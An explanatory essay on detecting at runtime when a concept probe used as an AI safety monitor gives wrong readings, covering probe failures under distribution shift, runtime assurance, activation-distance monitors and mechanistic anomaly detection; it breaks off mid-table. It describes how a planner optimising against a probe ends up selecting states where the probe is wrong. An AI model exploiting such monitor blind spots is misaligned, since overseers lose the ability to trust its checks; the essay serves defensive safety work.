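# Detecting at Runtime When a Concept Probe Is Wrong

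## Concept probes, how they go wrong, and what a safety guarantee needs from them

A concept probe is a small classifier that uses a neural network's internal numbers to detect a human concept, such as whether a request is harmful or whether a speaker is lying. Researchers first trained probes to study what networks represent. Developers now also run them as safety monitors, since a probe reuses numbers that the network computes anyway and adds very little computation.

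Probes also matter to the more ambitious project of proving, before deployment, that an AI system will not cause certain harms. People describe those harms in human concepts, while a learned system works in long lists of numbers. A probe can connect the two, but if the probe is wrong, the harm can happen despite the proof. Nobody can yet prove that a probe will be correct on every input it receives. Some researchers therefore accept that the probe will sometimes be wrong, and try to build a separate detector that flags its errors while the system is running, so that the system can stop or switch to something safer.

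Suppose a company uses an AI planner to run a secure building. The planner receives camera images, controls the doors, the lights and a few maintenance robots, and chooses its actions by predicting the outcome of each possible plan. The company's one firm requirement is that the vault stay intact. No engineer can write "the vault is intact" as a formula over pixels, so the engineers train a probe to detect it.

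### Activations, probes and thresholds

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which computes a vector of numbers called its activations. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) examines language models in which these vectors have between 3,584 and 5,120 entries. In these models, an input becomes a point in a space of several thousand dimensions at each layer. A probe is a rule that divides this space into a part where the concept holds and a part where it does not.

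The simplest such rule is linear. Writing x for the activations, a linear probe computes the score

s(x) = w · x + b

where w is a vector of weights, one for each entry of x, and b is a single number, the offset. If the score lies above a threshold, usually zero, the reading is "intact"; otherwise it is "not intact". The points with a score of exactly zero form a flat boundary through the space, and the score measures how far from that boundary x lies, and on which side. Only movement along w changes the score. As Tsatsos notes, the activations can move any distance at right angles to w and the score stays the same.

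To find w and b, the engineers need labelled examples, here recordings of ordinary days and staged break-ins. They run each recording through the model, store the activations, and usually fit the probe by logistic regression. This method converts the score into an estimated probability and adjusts w and b until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. A score of zero corresponds to an estimated probability of one half, so zero is the default threshold. A cruder method skips the fitting and sets w to the mean activations of the positive examples minus the mean activations of the negative ones.

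Bajwa and Poesio (2026) compared the two methods in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, and their deception probes show how much depends on the examples. They cut the last five words from each of 306 true statements and gave each shortened statement to an assistant twice, once after a system prompt describing the assistant as honest and once after one describing it as deceptive. The probe receives activations only from the statement, because the words of the system prompt would reveal the label.

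Researchers usually grade a probe by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It depends only on the order of the scores. If some change in the cameras added ten to every score, the vault probe's AUROC would stay the same, but many "not intact" readings could turn into "intact". A high AUROC means that a good threshold exists for the data at hand, but not that the company is using it.

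### Where a probe enters a safety guarantee

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a general form for proofs of safety, with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable certificate that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. The certificate may be a full proof or an upper bound on the probability of a violation.

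In the vault example, the world model predicts how the building will respond to the planner's actions, the specification requires the vault to stay intact at every moment, and the verifier checks each plan before the planner may carry it out. The certificate is relative to the world model, so it covers the real building only to the extent that the model describes the building and the specification captures what the company meant.

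The probe is part of the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues grade specifications on a scale from 0, where there is none, to 7, a complete account of everything people might want. At level 4, the specification is a logical formula whose basic terms are neural components, each of which ties a human concept to physical states. In the specification "At every step, the vault is intact", for example, "at every step" is logic and "the vault is intact" is a probe. The world model starts from its internal description of the present and computes a sequence of activations, one vector for each future step of the plan. The verifier then shows that the probe's score stays above the threshold at every step, for every disturbance that the model allows. This proves that the computed activations stay in the region of activation space that the probe classifies as "intact". To conclude that the vault itself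 stays intact, the company also needs the premise that the vault is intact whenever the probe reads "intact", which the verifier's work does not support.

Small systems of this kind already exist in robotics. In *AnySafe* (2025), a classifier takes as input the latent state of a world model, which is the compressed internal description the model uses to make predictions. The specification is the set of latent states for which the classifier outputs zero or less, and the rest of the system learns to keep the robot out of that set. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) describes how such a classifier is trained. Training pushes its output below zero on unsafe examples and adjusts the world model at the same time, in the hope that the latent state will keep the information the classifier needs. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring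 the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, attach a similar classifier to a planner. When the classifier rates a proposed action as unsafe, a backup policy takes over. They warn that a certificate on the latent state does not automatically certify the true system.

The missing premise has an exact form in Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*. Let x now stand for the physical state, h(x) for its true safety (zero or more means safe), E for the encoder that turns the state into a latent, and φ for the safety score that the system computes from the latent. The score certifies safety if

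φ(E(x)) ≤ h(x) for every state x that the system can reach.

In words, the score never overstates how safe the world is. They then construct a system for which no such score exists. The encoder keeps only one of the two parts of the system's state. The hidden part grows exponentially and lowers true safety, but doesn't affect the part the encoder keeps. In the vault example, the latent might record the door but omit a tunnel under the floor. The world model predicts the door perfectly, but two histories produce identical latents, and in one of them the vault is lost. A monitor given only latents and actions can't tell the two histories apart. This system is a worst case built by hand, and a certificate with a safety margin may still be possible if the hidden part settles down by itself or leaves some trace in what the encoder keeps.

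Dalrymple and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, and conclude that a specification may need to be highly accurate when a strong planner optimizes against it. A planner that searches thousands of plans for one that the probe labels "intact" is, in effect, also searching for states where the probe is wrong. If plans that reach those states take less effort than plans that really keep the object intact, the planner will tend to pick them. The probe's error rate on the selected plans may therefore be far higher than the rate engineers measured on ordinary recordings.

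### How readings go wrong

A probe learns whatever most easily separates its training examples, which may not be the intended concept. For example, if every staged break-in left the vault door open, a probe meant to detect whether the vault is intact could learn to detect only whether the door is closed. It would pass every test the engineers could run on their recordings, but would still classify the vault as intact if a thief came in through the floor.

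Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found something similar in probes for harmful requests. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new examples from the collections used in training, but their accuracy fell sharply on other collections. One probe, on the model Gemma-3-27b, scored 99.4% on familiar data but caught none of the harmful requests in a collection called HarmBench. To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers replaced the harmful content of requests but kept the phrasing, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these harmless rewrites correctly. Accuracy rose to between 83% and 100% when the same harmless content was phrased differently, so the probes had mostly learned how harmful requests are worded.

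Better training data helps with this, but it is less clear how much. Bajwa and Poesio, who had taken such care over the wording, tested five deception probes on Llama-3.1-8B. Three reached an AUROC of 1.000 in distribution, meaning on held-out examples of the same kind as the training data. On two other sets pooled together, the best AUROC was 0.722. One of these sets resembles the training data, in that only the system prompt separates honest from deceptive examples, and the best score there was 0.992. In the other, characters in a role-play have a reason to lie and the answers themselves differ, and the best score was 0.706. Model size may explain part of this gap, since Bajwa and Poesio report that an earlier probe on a 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.964 on the same role-plays. The best score among their probes for high-stakes situations also fell, from 0.996 to 0.774.

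Tsatsos built probes for harmful requests from XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that uses the same alarming words in safe and unsafe requests ("How can I kill a Python process?" is one of the safe ones). On prompts of this design, the probes beat a classifier that uses only the text by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC, so they pick up something beyond vocabulary. But on a second benchmark, OR-Bench, they wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sound harmful. The problem is not limited to harmful requests or small research models. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained over 2,000 probes to judge whether a model's answer is reliable, and found poor robustness beyond mild shifts in the data. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) concludes that robustness to distribution shift, a difference between the inputs in training and those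 in use, remains difficult for both probes and language-model classifiers.

Even a probe that ranks examples well can give wrong readings if its threshold does not carry over to new data. New lighting in the vault, for example, might slightly lower every score, whether the vault is intact or breached. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, but it caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. The probes also ranked OR-Bench prompts less well, so the threshold does not explain the whole drop. Its effect is clearer when the probes are moved to distilled models, which are successors that developers train on a stronger model's written reasoning. The probes ranked OR-Bench prompts about as well as before the move, with AUROC changing by at most 0.042, but the share of benign but harmful-sounding prompts that scored above the threshold of zero rose to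 between 38% and 68%.

Updates to the underlying model can also damage the ranking, for example if the company retrains its world model on a year of new recordings but leaves the probe unchanged. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, measured the effect of updates on probes for four concepts in two language models. AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in only 1% to 3% of cases after quantisation, which stores a model's weights in fewer bits, but in 43% to 54% of cases after fine-tuning, which changes what the model has learned. Probes retrained on the updated model recovered most of the loss, so the information was usually still there but had moved away from the direction w.

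This looks at odds with Tsatsos, whose probes kept their AUROC through much heavier retraining. The concept being probed explains some of the difference. Duan's probes for personal information had large drops in 57% of cases, but those trained on XSTest, the source of Tsatsos's prompts, did so in only 8%. The concept can't explain all of it, because *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that XSTest probes on one small model lost roughly 8 to 10 AUROC points after fine-tuning. Nobody seems able to say in general which probes will keep working after which updates, although Duan could predict a good part of the degradation in advance.

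The smallest source of error is rounding in the computer's arithmetic. The rounding depends on the order of the additions, which changes with the batch size (the number of inputs processed at once), so the same input can produce slightly different activations on different occasions. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) compared the readings of the same probes under different batch sizes and number formats. It found that 0.076% of readings changed for activations taken at the end of the prompt, and 2.8% for activations taken at the 20th generated token. Nearly all of the increase came from cases where rounding had changed the text the model wrote. In those cases, 12.9% of readings changed, compared with about 0.15% where the text stayed the same. In 32-bit, the most precise format, changing the batch size altered none of 201,960 readings.

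Most of these flips don't show up in overall accuracy, because they go in both directions and cancel out. At the twentieth word-piece, accuracy changed by only 0.31 percentage points. Khatri used easy tasks, sentiment and spam, and expects safety probes to be more sensitive because their margins are narrower. A world model that feeds its own predictions back in as inputs has the same kind of loop as a language model writing text, so the larger figure could plausibly apply to the vault planner.

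### Certificates, alarms and fallbacks

These failures need different responses. A company knows when it has retrained its world model and can retest the probe before switching it on. Rounding affects readings close to the threshold, so a rule that flags scores near the threshold would catch most of these errors. A probe that has learned a correlate of the concept, or whose threshold no longer fits the data, is more dangerous because its score may be far on the wrong side of the threshold, with no sign of the error in the score itself.

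One remedy would be to certify the probe by establishing, before deployment, a bound on its error over a stated set of inputs. For the vault, the bound might be that, on all states the building can reach under the planner's control, the probability of a wrong reading is at most one in ten thousand per step. The set of inputs matters as much as the number, since a bound over last year's recordings would not cover a tunnel. The number also has to be small. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if a world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The same calculation would apply to the probe's error, so a bound of one in ten thousand per step leaves a guarantee of about 90% over a thousand steps. A probe whose AUROC falls from 1.000 to 0.706 on an unfamiliar set of role-plays is far from supporting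 any such bound.

The alternative is to leave the probe uncertified and monitor it as it runs. A failure detector is a runtime check that raises an alarm when a reading should not be trusted. A fallback is what the system does after an alarm, such as halting the robots and locking the doors, handing over to a simpler controller, consulting another signal, or calling a guard. Each reading then has one of four outcomes.

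| | No alarm | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **Reading is correct** | The planner carries on | False alarm |
| **Reading is wrong** | Missed failure | The fallback takes over in time, if it works |

A missed failure is a wrong reading that raises no alarm, and a false alarm is an alarm on a correct reading. Both terms describe errors by the failure detector. When Tsatsos's probes flag a harmless prompt as unsafe, that is a wrong reading rather than a false alarm, and a good failure detector would raise an alarm over it.

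Coverage is the share of readings that the detector lets through. If 100 of 10,000 readings of the vault are wrong, and a detector raises an alarm on 80 of the wrong readings and 5% of the correct ones, it misses 20 failures and raises 495 false alarms. Coverage is about 94%, and the error rate among the readings that get through drops from 1% to about 0.2%. A detector that always raised the alarm would miss no failures, but it would have no coverage, and the planner would never plan. A low number of missed failures therefore means little without knowing the coverage.

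In their work on the guaranteed-safe programme, Dalrymple and colleagues already call for world models that people can monitor at run time. Their sketch of a safe self-driving car includes monitors that check whether the model's assumptions still hold and take backup action if they do not. The backup system has its own, more restricted specification and a world model with weaker assumptions. The car's monitors check assumptions about the road and the traffic. A monitor for a probe would instead have to check the link between the activations and the concept, without a correct answer to compare with at run time.

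A failure detector with a fallback could replace a certificate for the probe, but the company would then rely on two premises instead of one. In the vault example, the original premise is that the vault is intact whenever the probe reads "intact". With the detector, the company must instead assume that the vault is intact whenever the probe reads "intact" and no alarm sounds, and that the fallback keeps the vault intact after an alarm. The probe can then be wrong any number of times, provided that the alarm sounds each time and the fallback can handle how often that happens.

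## The view that a monitor and a fallback can replace certification

Engineers who build aircraft and robots have worked this way for decades, and they call the practice runtime assurance. When they can't verify a component, they let it run, monitor the system around it, and pass control to a simpler backup before the system gets into danger. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a school of thought that would certify controllers nobody can verify to current standards by putting the burden of verification on the monitor, the switch and the backup. In the vault example, the probe would take the place of such a controller, and the company would verify the other three parts.

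### The Simplex architecture

The usual design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in the 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008), whose dissertation Sha supervised, presents it as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha (2008) explains the principle with a sorting example. An engineer has a slow program that she has proved correct and a fast one that is too complicated to verify. She runs the fast one in isolation, where a small verified module lets it rearrange the items but not add, change or delete any. When the fast program finishes, the module checks in one pass that the list is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program misses its deadline, the slow program sorts the items instead.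 The final list is always correct, however bad the fast program is, and Sha notes that even a person could do the fast program's job.

Sorting is an easy case because checking that a list is sorted takes much less work than sorting it. A flight controller's commands are harder to check because nobody can immediately tell whether they are right. Sha's system instead checks where a command would lead, and carries it out only if the simple controller could still keep the aircraft stable afterwards.

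*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) gives the steps in more detail. The designers first define the admissible states, which satisfy every safety constraint. They then find the recoverable states, which are the admissible states from which the simple controller can keep the system within the recoverable set indefinitely. The switch has to act before the unverified controller can take the system out of this set. A common rule is to shrink the set by a margin, based on how fast the state can change and the time between checks, and to switch to the simple controller whenever the state is outside the smaller set. The switch can also hand control back to the unverified controller, and in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) it does so once the system is safe and stable.

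Suppose one of the building's maintenance robots moves at up to 2 metres per second and needs 1 metre to brake from that speed. Braking at least 1 metre from the vault wall will then prevent a collision. If the switch checks the distance every tenth of a second, the robot can come at most 0.2 metres closer between checks, so the switch applies the brakes at any distance below 1.2 metres. The proof that the robot never hits the wall depends on the brakes, the switch and the distance sensor, and it holds however complicated or unreliable the planner is.

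The proof also depends on the surrounding parts, and Sha lists three properties to verify. The unverified software must be unable to corrupt the switch or the simple component, the simple component must run on time, and it must keep working under all the faults the designers have assumed. His real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated controller written for that aircraft and a secondary one based on the 747's control laws, which had been in use for over 25 years. The new controller is supposed to stay within the range of flight that the secondary one can stabilise.

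In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) later proved that checks made at run time can replace advance verification of even the backup controller. In one of their case studies, groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks provably avoid collisions, even though the networks sometimes issue unsafe commands.

### Runtime assurance in aviation

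The international standards organisation ASTM has published an aviation standard for this approach, F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). The standard offers runtime assurance as an alternative to assuring a component at design time, mainly for unmanned aircraft. It applies to any "complex function" that has not gone through the accepted aviation processes, and gives machine learning as an example.

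One of the standard's appendices describes the ground collision avoidance system that the US Air Force has fielded on its F-16s. The unassured component is the pilot, who may become disoriented or lose consciousness. The system monitors the aircraft's state and leaves the pilot in control until a crash into the ground is imminent. An autopilot then pulls the aircraft away and returns control once the flight path is clear of terrain, so nobody has to certify that the pilot will stay conscious.

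ASTM intends the standard to let manufacturers upgrade the complex function after certification with as few changes to the approval as possible, which would suit a company that keeps retraining its models. If the same held for probes, the vault company could replace its probe every month and keep its safety case, as long as the failure detector and the fallback still worked with the new probe.

In return, the standard sets strict requirements for the monitor and the fallback. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who worked on the standard's second edition, explain in *ASTM F3269* that these parts need the level of assurance that the function they keep in bounds would otherwise have needed. The fallback may use only assured data, so the system must first check any data from an unassured source for validity and consistency. The designer has to specify an acceptable rate of false alarms, and should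 not use the method to make up for a badly designed complex function.

The standard also restricts where the system may operate. For each fallback i, the designer works out the set Rᵢ of situations in which design-time evidence shows that it keeps the system safe. For each monitor j, the designer works out the set Mⱼ of situations in which similar evidence shows that it detects misbehaviour. The system may then run only in

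D = (R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ …) ∩ (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …)

that is, where at least one fallback and at least one monitor work. If the vault company has a reliable guard but a failure detector that it has validated only in daylight, D contains no nights, and the planner has to stop at dusk. The standard therefore spares the complex function from design-time assurance, but not the monitor. To follow it, the company would need evidence, gathered before deployment, that its detector notices wrong readings.

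Engineers have already applied this pattern to learned components. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) used the first edition of the standard and allowed a learned component to behave unexpectedly as long as this did not affect safety. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) similarly describes a runtime layer that limits the learned controller's authority without trying to make the controller fully verifiable. *GURU* (2026) extends the pattern to a hierarchy of learned agents, with a rules engine that determines when a validated solver or collision-avoidance algorithm takes over.

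### What the monitor has to check

A monitor also has to raise the alarm early enough. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, point out that ordinary software can often monitor the critical property itself and stop the program when it fails. A physical system can't go back and take a different action. If a self-driving car has to stay at least a foot from other cars, a monitor that raises the alarm only when the gap shrinks to a foot may do so too late to prevent a collision. It has to check the stopping distance, which depends on the car's speed.

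Mitsch and Platzer derive such conditions by proof, using a method called ModelPlex. The engineers write a model α of one control cycle, which covers the choices open to the controller and the physics that follows. They then prove, before the system runs, that

A → [α*] S

This means that if the assumptions A hold at the start, the safety condition S holds after any number of cycles, whichever permitted choices the controller makes. The proof uses an invariant, a condition that follows from A, remains true after every cycle and implies S.

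This theorem is about a model, so to connect it to the real car, the monitor checks whether any run of the model could lead from one measurement to the next. Suppose that, according to the model, a quantity x changes only at the rate x² + x. Starting from 2, x can only grow, so a measurement of 2 followed by 3 fits the model, but if the next measurement is 1, the fallback takes over. ModelPlex turns the check into an arithmetic formula that a computer can evaluate while the car is driving, and proves that the formula is correct.

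Mitsch and Platzer also prove that the fallback preserves safety under certain conditions. If the monitor catches a bad command before it reaches the motors, the fallback can replace the command and the invariant still holds. If the physics departs from the model, the theorem applies only when the fallback takes over as soon as the departure begins. The method can allow for imperfect sensors, provided that the true value lies within a known distance of the measurement.

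The vault company could use all this for its doors and robots, which have positions and speeds that sensors can measure. It couldn't do the same for the vault, because no sensor measures "intact" with a known error. Mitsch and Platzer stress that a monitor's observations bear on safety only if a proof of correctness links the two. For the vault, that proof would have to show that the reading is correct whenever the failure detector raises no alarm.

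In some AI systems the difficulty does not arise, because the monitor can read everything it needs exactly. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for language-model agents that act by calling software tools. One of its rules allows an airline agent to cancel a reservation only after checking that the passenger has not yet flown any part of it. Before each call, the monitor checks the proposed call and the record of earlier ones against every rule. It blocks any call that would break a rule, and a plan drawn up beforehand gives the agent alternatives. On 207 tasks with four language models, the agents broke no rules, while under competing methods at most 93% of tasks were free of violations.

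He and colleagues also found that an agent can still get its work done when a monitor blocks some of its calls. With SOTERIA, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88% of the airline tasks without breaking a rule, against 56% with the best competing method. The perfect record on rules is partly by design, since the monitor enforces the same rules that define a violation. It also depends on people having written the rules correctly, and the team corrected some of them while auditing the results. But every term in the rules refers to a tool, an input or a returned value, so checking whether a rule applies doesn't require a probe. The vault company could monitor the commands that its planner sends to the doors in the same way. It couldn't check whether the vault is intact this way, because that isn't a command and no database returns the answer.

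### Marking the range where a probe works

A failure detector for the vault therefore has to work from examples. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues argue in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) that a machine-learning model can't achieve the required guarantee on its own, and they propose running it beside a monitor. A monitor for a conventional system can compare the system's behaviour with a clear specification, but a learned model often comes with only samples, so its monitor has to predict from them whether the model is safe on the current input.

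They acknowledge that a monitor which lets no input pass without a warning would make the network safe but leave it performing badly. Their own design records the network's inputs, or the features it computes from them, along with its decisions. It groups similar records into clusters and draws a box around each cluster. Some boxes contain good behaviour and others bad behaviour. If a new case falls into a good box, the monitor accepts the network's decision, and if it falls into a bad box, the monitor rejects it. The aim is a guarantee of the form

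P(error ≤ ε) > 1 − δ

that is, with confidence above 1 − δ, the probability of an error is at most ε. One part of the argument bounds the error inside each box, using the recorded cases there, and another bounds the probability that a future input falls outside the boxes the monitor knows. Bensalem and colleagues leave the combination of the two bounds to future work. They consider a guarantee of no failures at all infeasible in practice, because the environment is too uncertain.

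The same idea works with a probe. The engineers take activations from a trusted set of examples, on which they know the model and the probe behave normally. They mark out the region these activations occupy and measure the probe's error rate inside it. When the planner produces activations outside the region, the detector raises an alarm because the measured error rate no longer applies.

*Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) describes several ways to draw the region. The simplest records each neuron's lowest and highest values on the training data. If one neuron's activation ranged from −1 to 3 and another's from 0 to 5, the region is a rectangle, and the activations (2, 6) raise an alarm because the second value is too high. With thousands of neurons, the region is a box in thousands of dimensions. Another method records only whether each neuron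 is above or below a fixed value, and raises an alarm when the combination did not occur in the training data. A finer version divides each neuron's range into several intervals and stores the combinations of intervals.

When Cheng's team tried such monitors on a small race track, tiny changes in the light set off false alarms. He therefore widens the region in advance. For each training example, the method calculates an interval that is certain to contain each neuron's value under any input change up to size Δ, and the region covers all of these intervals. This provably rules out an alarm on any input within Δ of a training example. In a preliminary test, the false-alarm rate fell from 0.62% to 0.125%, and the monitor detected darkness, construction sites and ice on the track about as often as before.

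Cheng's proof limits false alarms, while the vault company needs a limit on missed failures. An alarm from his monitor proves that the input is unlike the training data, but the absence of an alarm proves very little. A box may contain large areas with no training examples, and the probe may be wrong in any of them. Widening the box can only add to the cases that pass without an alarm. Cheng also found that some monitors with no false alarms raised very few warnings.

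Part of the trouble with boxes is that they treat each activation separately. Suppose that two activations each range from −3 to 3 on the trusted set and nearly always rise and fall together. A box would accept a reading where the first is high and the second is low, even if this has never happened before. The Mahalanobis distance, named after the Indian statistician P. C. Mahalanobis, takes such relationships into account. For activations x, it is

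D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

where μ is the mean of the activations in the trusted set and Σ is their covariance matrix, a table of how much each activation varies and how strongly each pair varies together. The inverse Σ⁻¹ makes movement in a direction where the trusted activations vary a lot count for little, and movement in a direction where they hardly vary count for a lot.

Let the two activations, a and b, have a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The formula then becomes

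D² = (a² − 1.6ab + b²) / 0.36

At the point (2, 2), both activations are high, which often happens. D² is 1.6/0.36, or about 4.4, so the distance is about 2.1. At (2, −2), one activation is high and the other is low. D² is 14.4/0.36 = 40, so the distance is about 6.3. Both points have the same Euclidean distance from the mean, and a box from −3 to 3 for each activation would accept both. A detector that raises an alarm at distances above 3 flags only the second. If the trusted activations follow a normal distribution, it also raises a false alarm on about 1% of ordinary readings.

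In a real network whose activations have 3,584 entries, the covariance matrix contains about 6.4 million different numbers. Engineers can invert the estimated matrix only if the trusted set has more examples than an activation has entries, or if they simplify the problem first. Typical distances also grow with the number of entries, so engineers have to set the threshold from trusted examples.

The distance can also reflect movement at right angles to w, which does not affect a linear probe's score. A tunnel under the vault might therefore set off the alarm without changing the score, provided the world model keeps some trace of it. Only experiments can settle how often wrong readings come with unusual activations.

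### How the probabilities add up

Suppose the company has such a detector, and consider one step of the planner's work. Let V be a failure of the verified part, which here includes the verifier, the switch and the assumption that the world model predicts the building well enough. If V does not occur, the vault can come to harm in only two ways. In the first, the reading is wrong and no alarm sounds. In the second, an alarm sounds and the fallback fails. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so

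P(harm) ≤ P(V) + P(wrong reading, no alarm) + P(alarm, fallback fails)

The inequality holds whether or not the failures are independent. It is also conservative, because the second term includes cases where the probe reads "not intact" when the vault is fine, and those errors only stop a harmless plan.

Suppose a verified part fails once in a million steps, which is optimistic if it includes a learned world model. The first term is then 10⁻⁶. If the probe is wrong once in 1,000 steps and the detector catches 95% of the wrong readings, the second term is 0.001 × 0.05 = 5 × 10⁻⁵. If the alarm sounds on 2% of all steps and the fallback fails once in 10,000 alarms, the third term is 0.02 × 0.0001 = 2 × 10⁻⁶. The total is 5.3 × 10⁻⁵, and about 94% of it comes from wrong readings that the detector misses.

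The table compares this case with three others, using the same probe, verified part and fallback.

| Detector | Verified part fails | Missed failure | Alarm and fallback fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ | 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |
| Catches 95%, alarm on 2% of steps | 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Catches 99%, alarm on 10% of steps | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
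| Always raises the alarm | 10⁻⁶ | 0 | 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

If harm is as likely as the bound allows, the company has about a 37% chance of keeping the vault intact over a thousand steps without a detector, and about a 95% chance with the detector that catches 95% of errors. To reach the same result by certification alone, the company would have to prove that the probe is wrong at most once in about 19,000 steps. The best argument for the substitution is that, with the detector, the company needs only two much less demanding figures, one error in 1,000 steps and one miss in 20 errors, because the inequality multiplies them.

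A monitor that lets nothing pass is only as safe as its fallback. In the last row of the table, it is almost twice as dangerous as the detector that stays silent on 98% of steps. A failure rate of one in 10,000 alarms is plausible for a brake, but less so for a guard who has to walk to the vault. Rueß and Burton (2022) note in *Safe AI* that traditional safety engineering relied on a responsible person to take over, and that an automatic emergency brake has no time to wait for one. At an alarm rate of 2%, even a good fallback has to handle 20 alarms in every thousand steps.

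Still, improving the fallback would help the company little in the main example. A fallback ten times as reliable lowers the total only from 5.3 × 10⁻⁵ to about 5.1 × 10⁻⁵, whereas a detector that catches 99% of wrong readings at the same alarm rate lowers it to 1.3 × 10⁻⁵. The total depends almost entirely on the detector's catch rate, which, unlike a robot's stopping distance, comes from tests. That rate also has to hold for the wrong readings the planner encounters, which may differ from those in the tests, so a statistical bound on misses is hard to obtain. If the detector caught only half of the wrong readings, the total would rise to about 5 × 10⁻⁴, and the chance of keeping the vault intact over a thousand steps would drop from 95% to about 60%.

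## The view that a reading is sound when it arises for its normal reasons

Boxes and Mahalanobis distances show how far an activation vector lies from the trusted ones, but not how the network arrived at it. A new lamp in the vault may push the activations far from the trusted set while the probe still reads correctly, and a thief who fools the cameras may leave the activations looking ordinary. Some researchers therefore want the detector to examine the causes of a reading, an approach called mechanistic anomaly detection. The detector raises an alarm if the probe reads "intact" for different reasons than on the trusted set, even when the input looks familiar, and raises no alarm if the reasons are the same.

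### The diamond and the cameras

Paul Christiano and Mark Xu developed the idea at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) describes a diamond in a vault, several cameras, and a model that very accurately predicts what the cameras will show over the next hour. The model predicts only pictures, which look the same whether the diamond is safe or a thief has tampered with the cameras. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of extracting the information a model holds about such cases.

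The owner first collects a trusted set of situations in which the diamond appears to stay in the vault and really does. In these situations the model predicts that millions of pixels will form the image of a diamond, that cameras at different angles will agree, and that the object will hardly change from one frame to the next. The owner then needs an explanation, π, of how the model's weights produce this specific pattern from these inputs. Saying that training made the model match reality isn't enough, because that would be equally true of any well-trained model.

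When the model predicts a safe-looking diamond on a new input, the detector tests whether π still accounts for the prediction. Suppose that, according to π, the picture is stable because the cameras record light from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same only because the thief copied the diamond's appearance, so π fails. It also fails if the thief feeds the cameras a recording. ARC argues that π would fail even if the copy were accurate to the last atom. A diamond's atoms normally stay in place because they withstand small disturbances, but the swap is an enormous disturbance that happened to leave the same arrangement.

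### The formal statement, applied to a probe

In general terms, let f be a function that turns an input x into a number, and let E[f] be its average over the trusted set. For a new input x*, the detector has to work out how much of the difference

f(x*) − E[f]

comes from the mechanisms that make f vary on the trusted set, and how much comes from new ones.

For a concept probe, f is the model and the probe taken together:

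f(x) = w · a(x) + b

where a(x) is the activation vector that the world model computes from x. The explanation then has to run all the way from the camera images to the probe's score. Suppose that the vault probe's score averages 0 on a trusted set that contains both quiet days and staged break-ins, and that a new plan scores 4, a confident "intact". If the usual mechanisms account for 3.8 of the 4, the reading is normal. If they account for only 0.5, then something that played no part on the trusted set has produced most of the score, and the detector should raise an alarm.

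This differs from looking for unusual inputs. As ARC points out, a model may handle an innocuous input abnormally and a strange one normally. The new lamp is a strange input, but if the probe still responds to the state of the walls and floor, its reading has the usual causes. In principle, a mechanistic detector could avoid many of the false alarms that a distance measure would raise and catch errors that the measure would miss.

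### Bad reasons in the trusted set

The trusted set may not be perfectly clean. A few cases of tampering may have slipped in, or the model may assign a small probability to tampering even in honest cases. A complete explanation of the model's behaviour would then include tampering among the normal reasons. ARC addresses this by looking for reasons that can be removed from the explanation while it still accounts for the behaviour.

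The engineers choose a number ε larger than the share of the behaviour they think bad reasons could account for. Any part of the explanation that still accounts for at least 1 − ε of the behaviour on the trusted set is "plausibly good". On a new input, the detector searches for the plausibly good part that explains the prediction least well, and raises an alarm if that part leaves the prediction unexplained.

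Suppose the vault can look intact for four separate reasons and ε is 0.1%. A plausibly good set of reasons then has to cover 99.9% of the trusted cases.

| Why the vault looks intact | Share of trusted cases | Covered by the other reasons | Alarm when this is the reason? |
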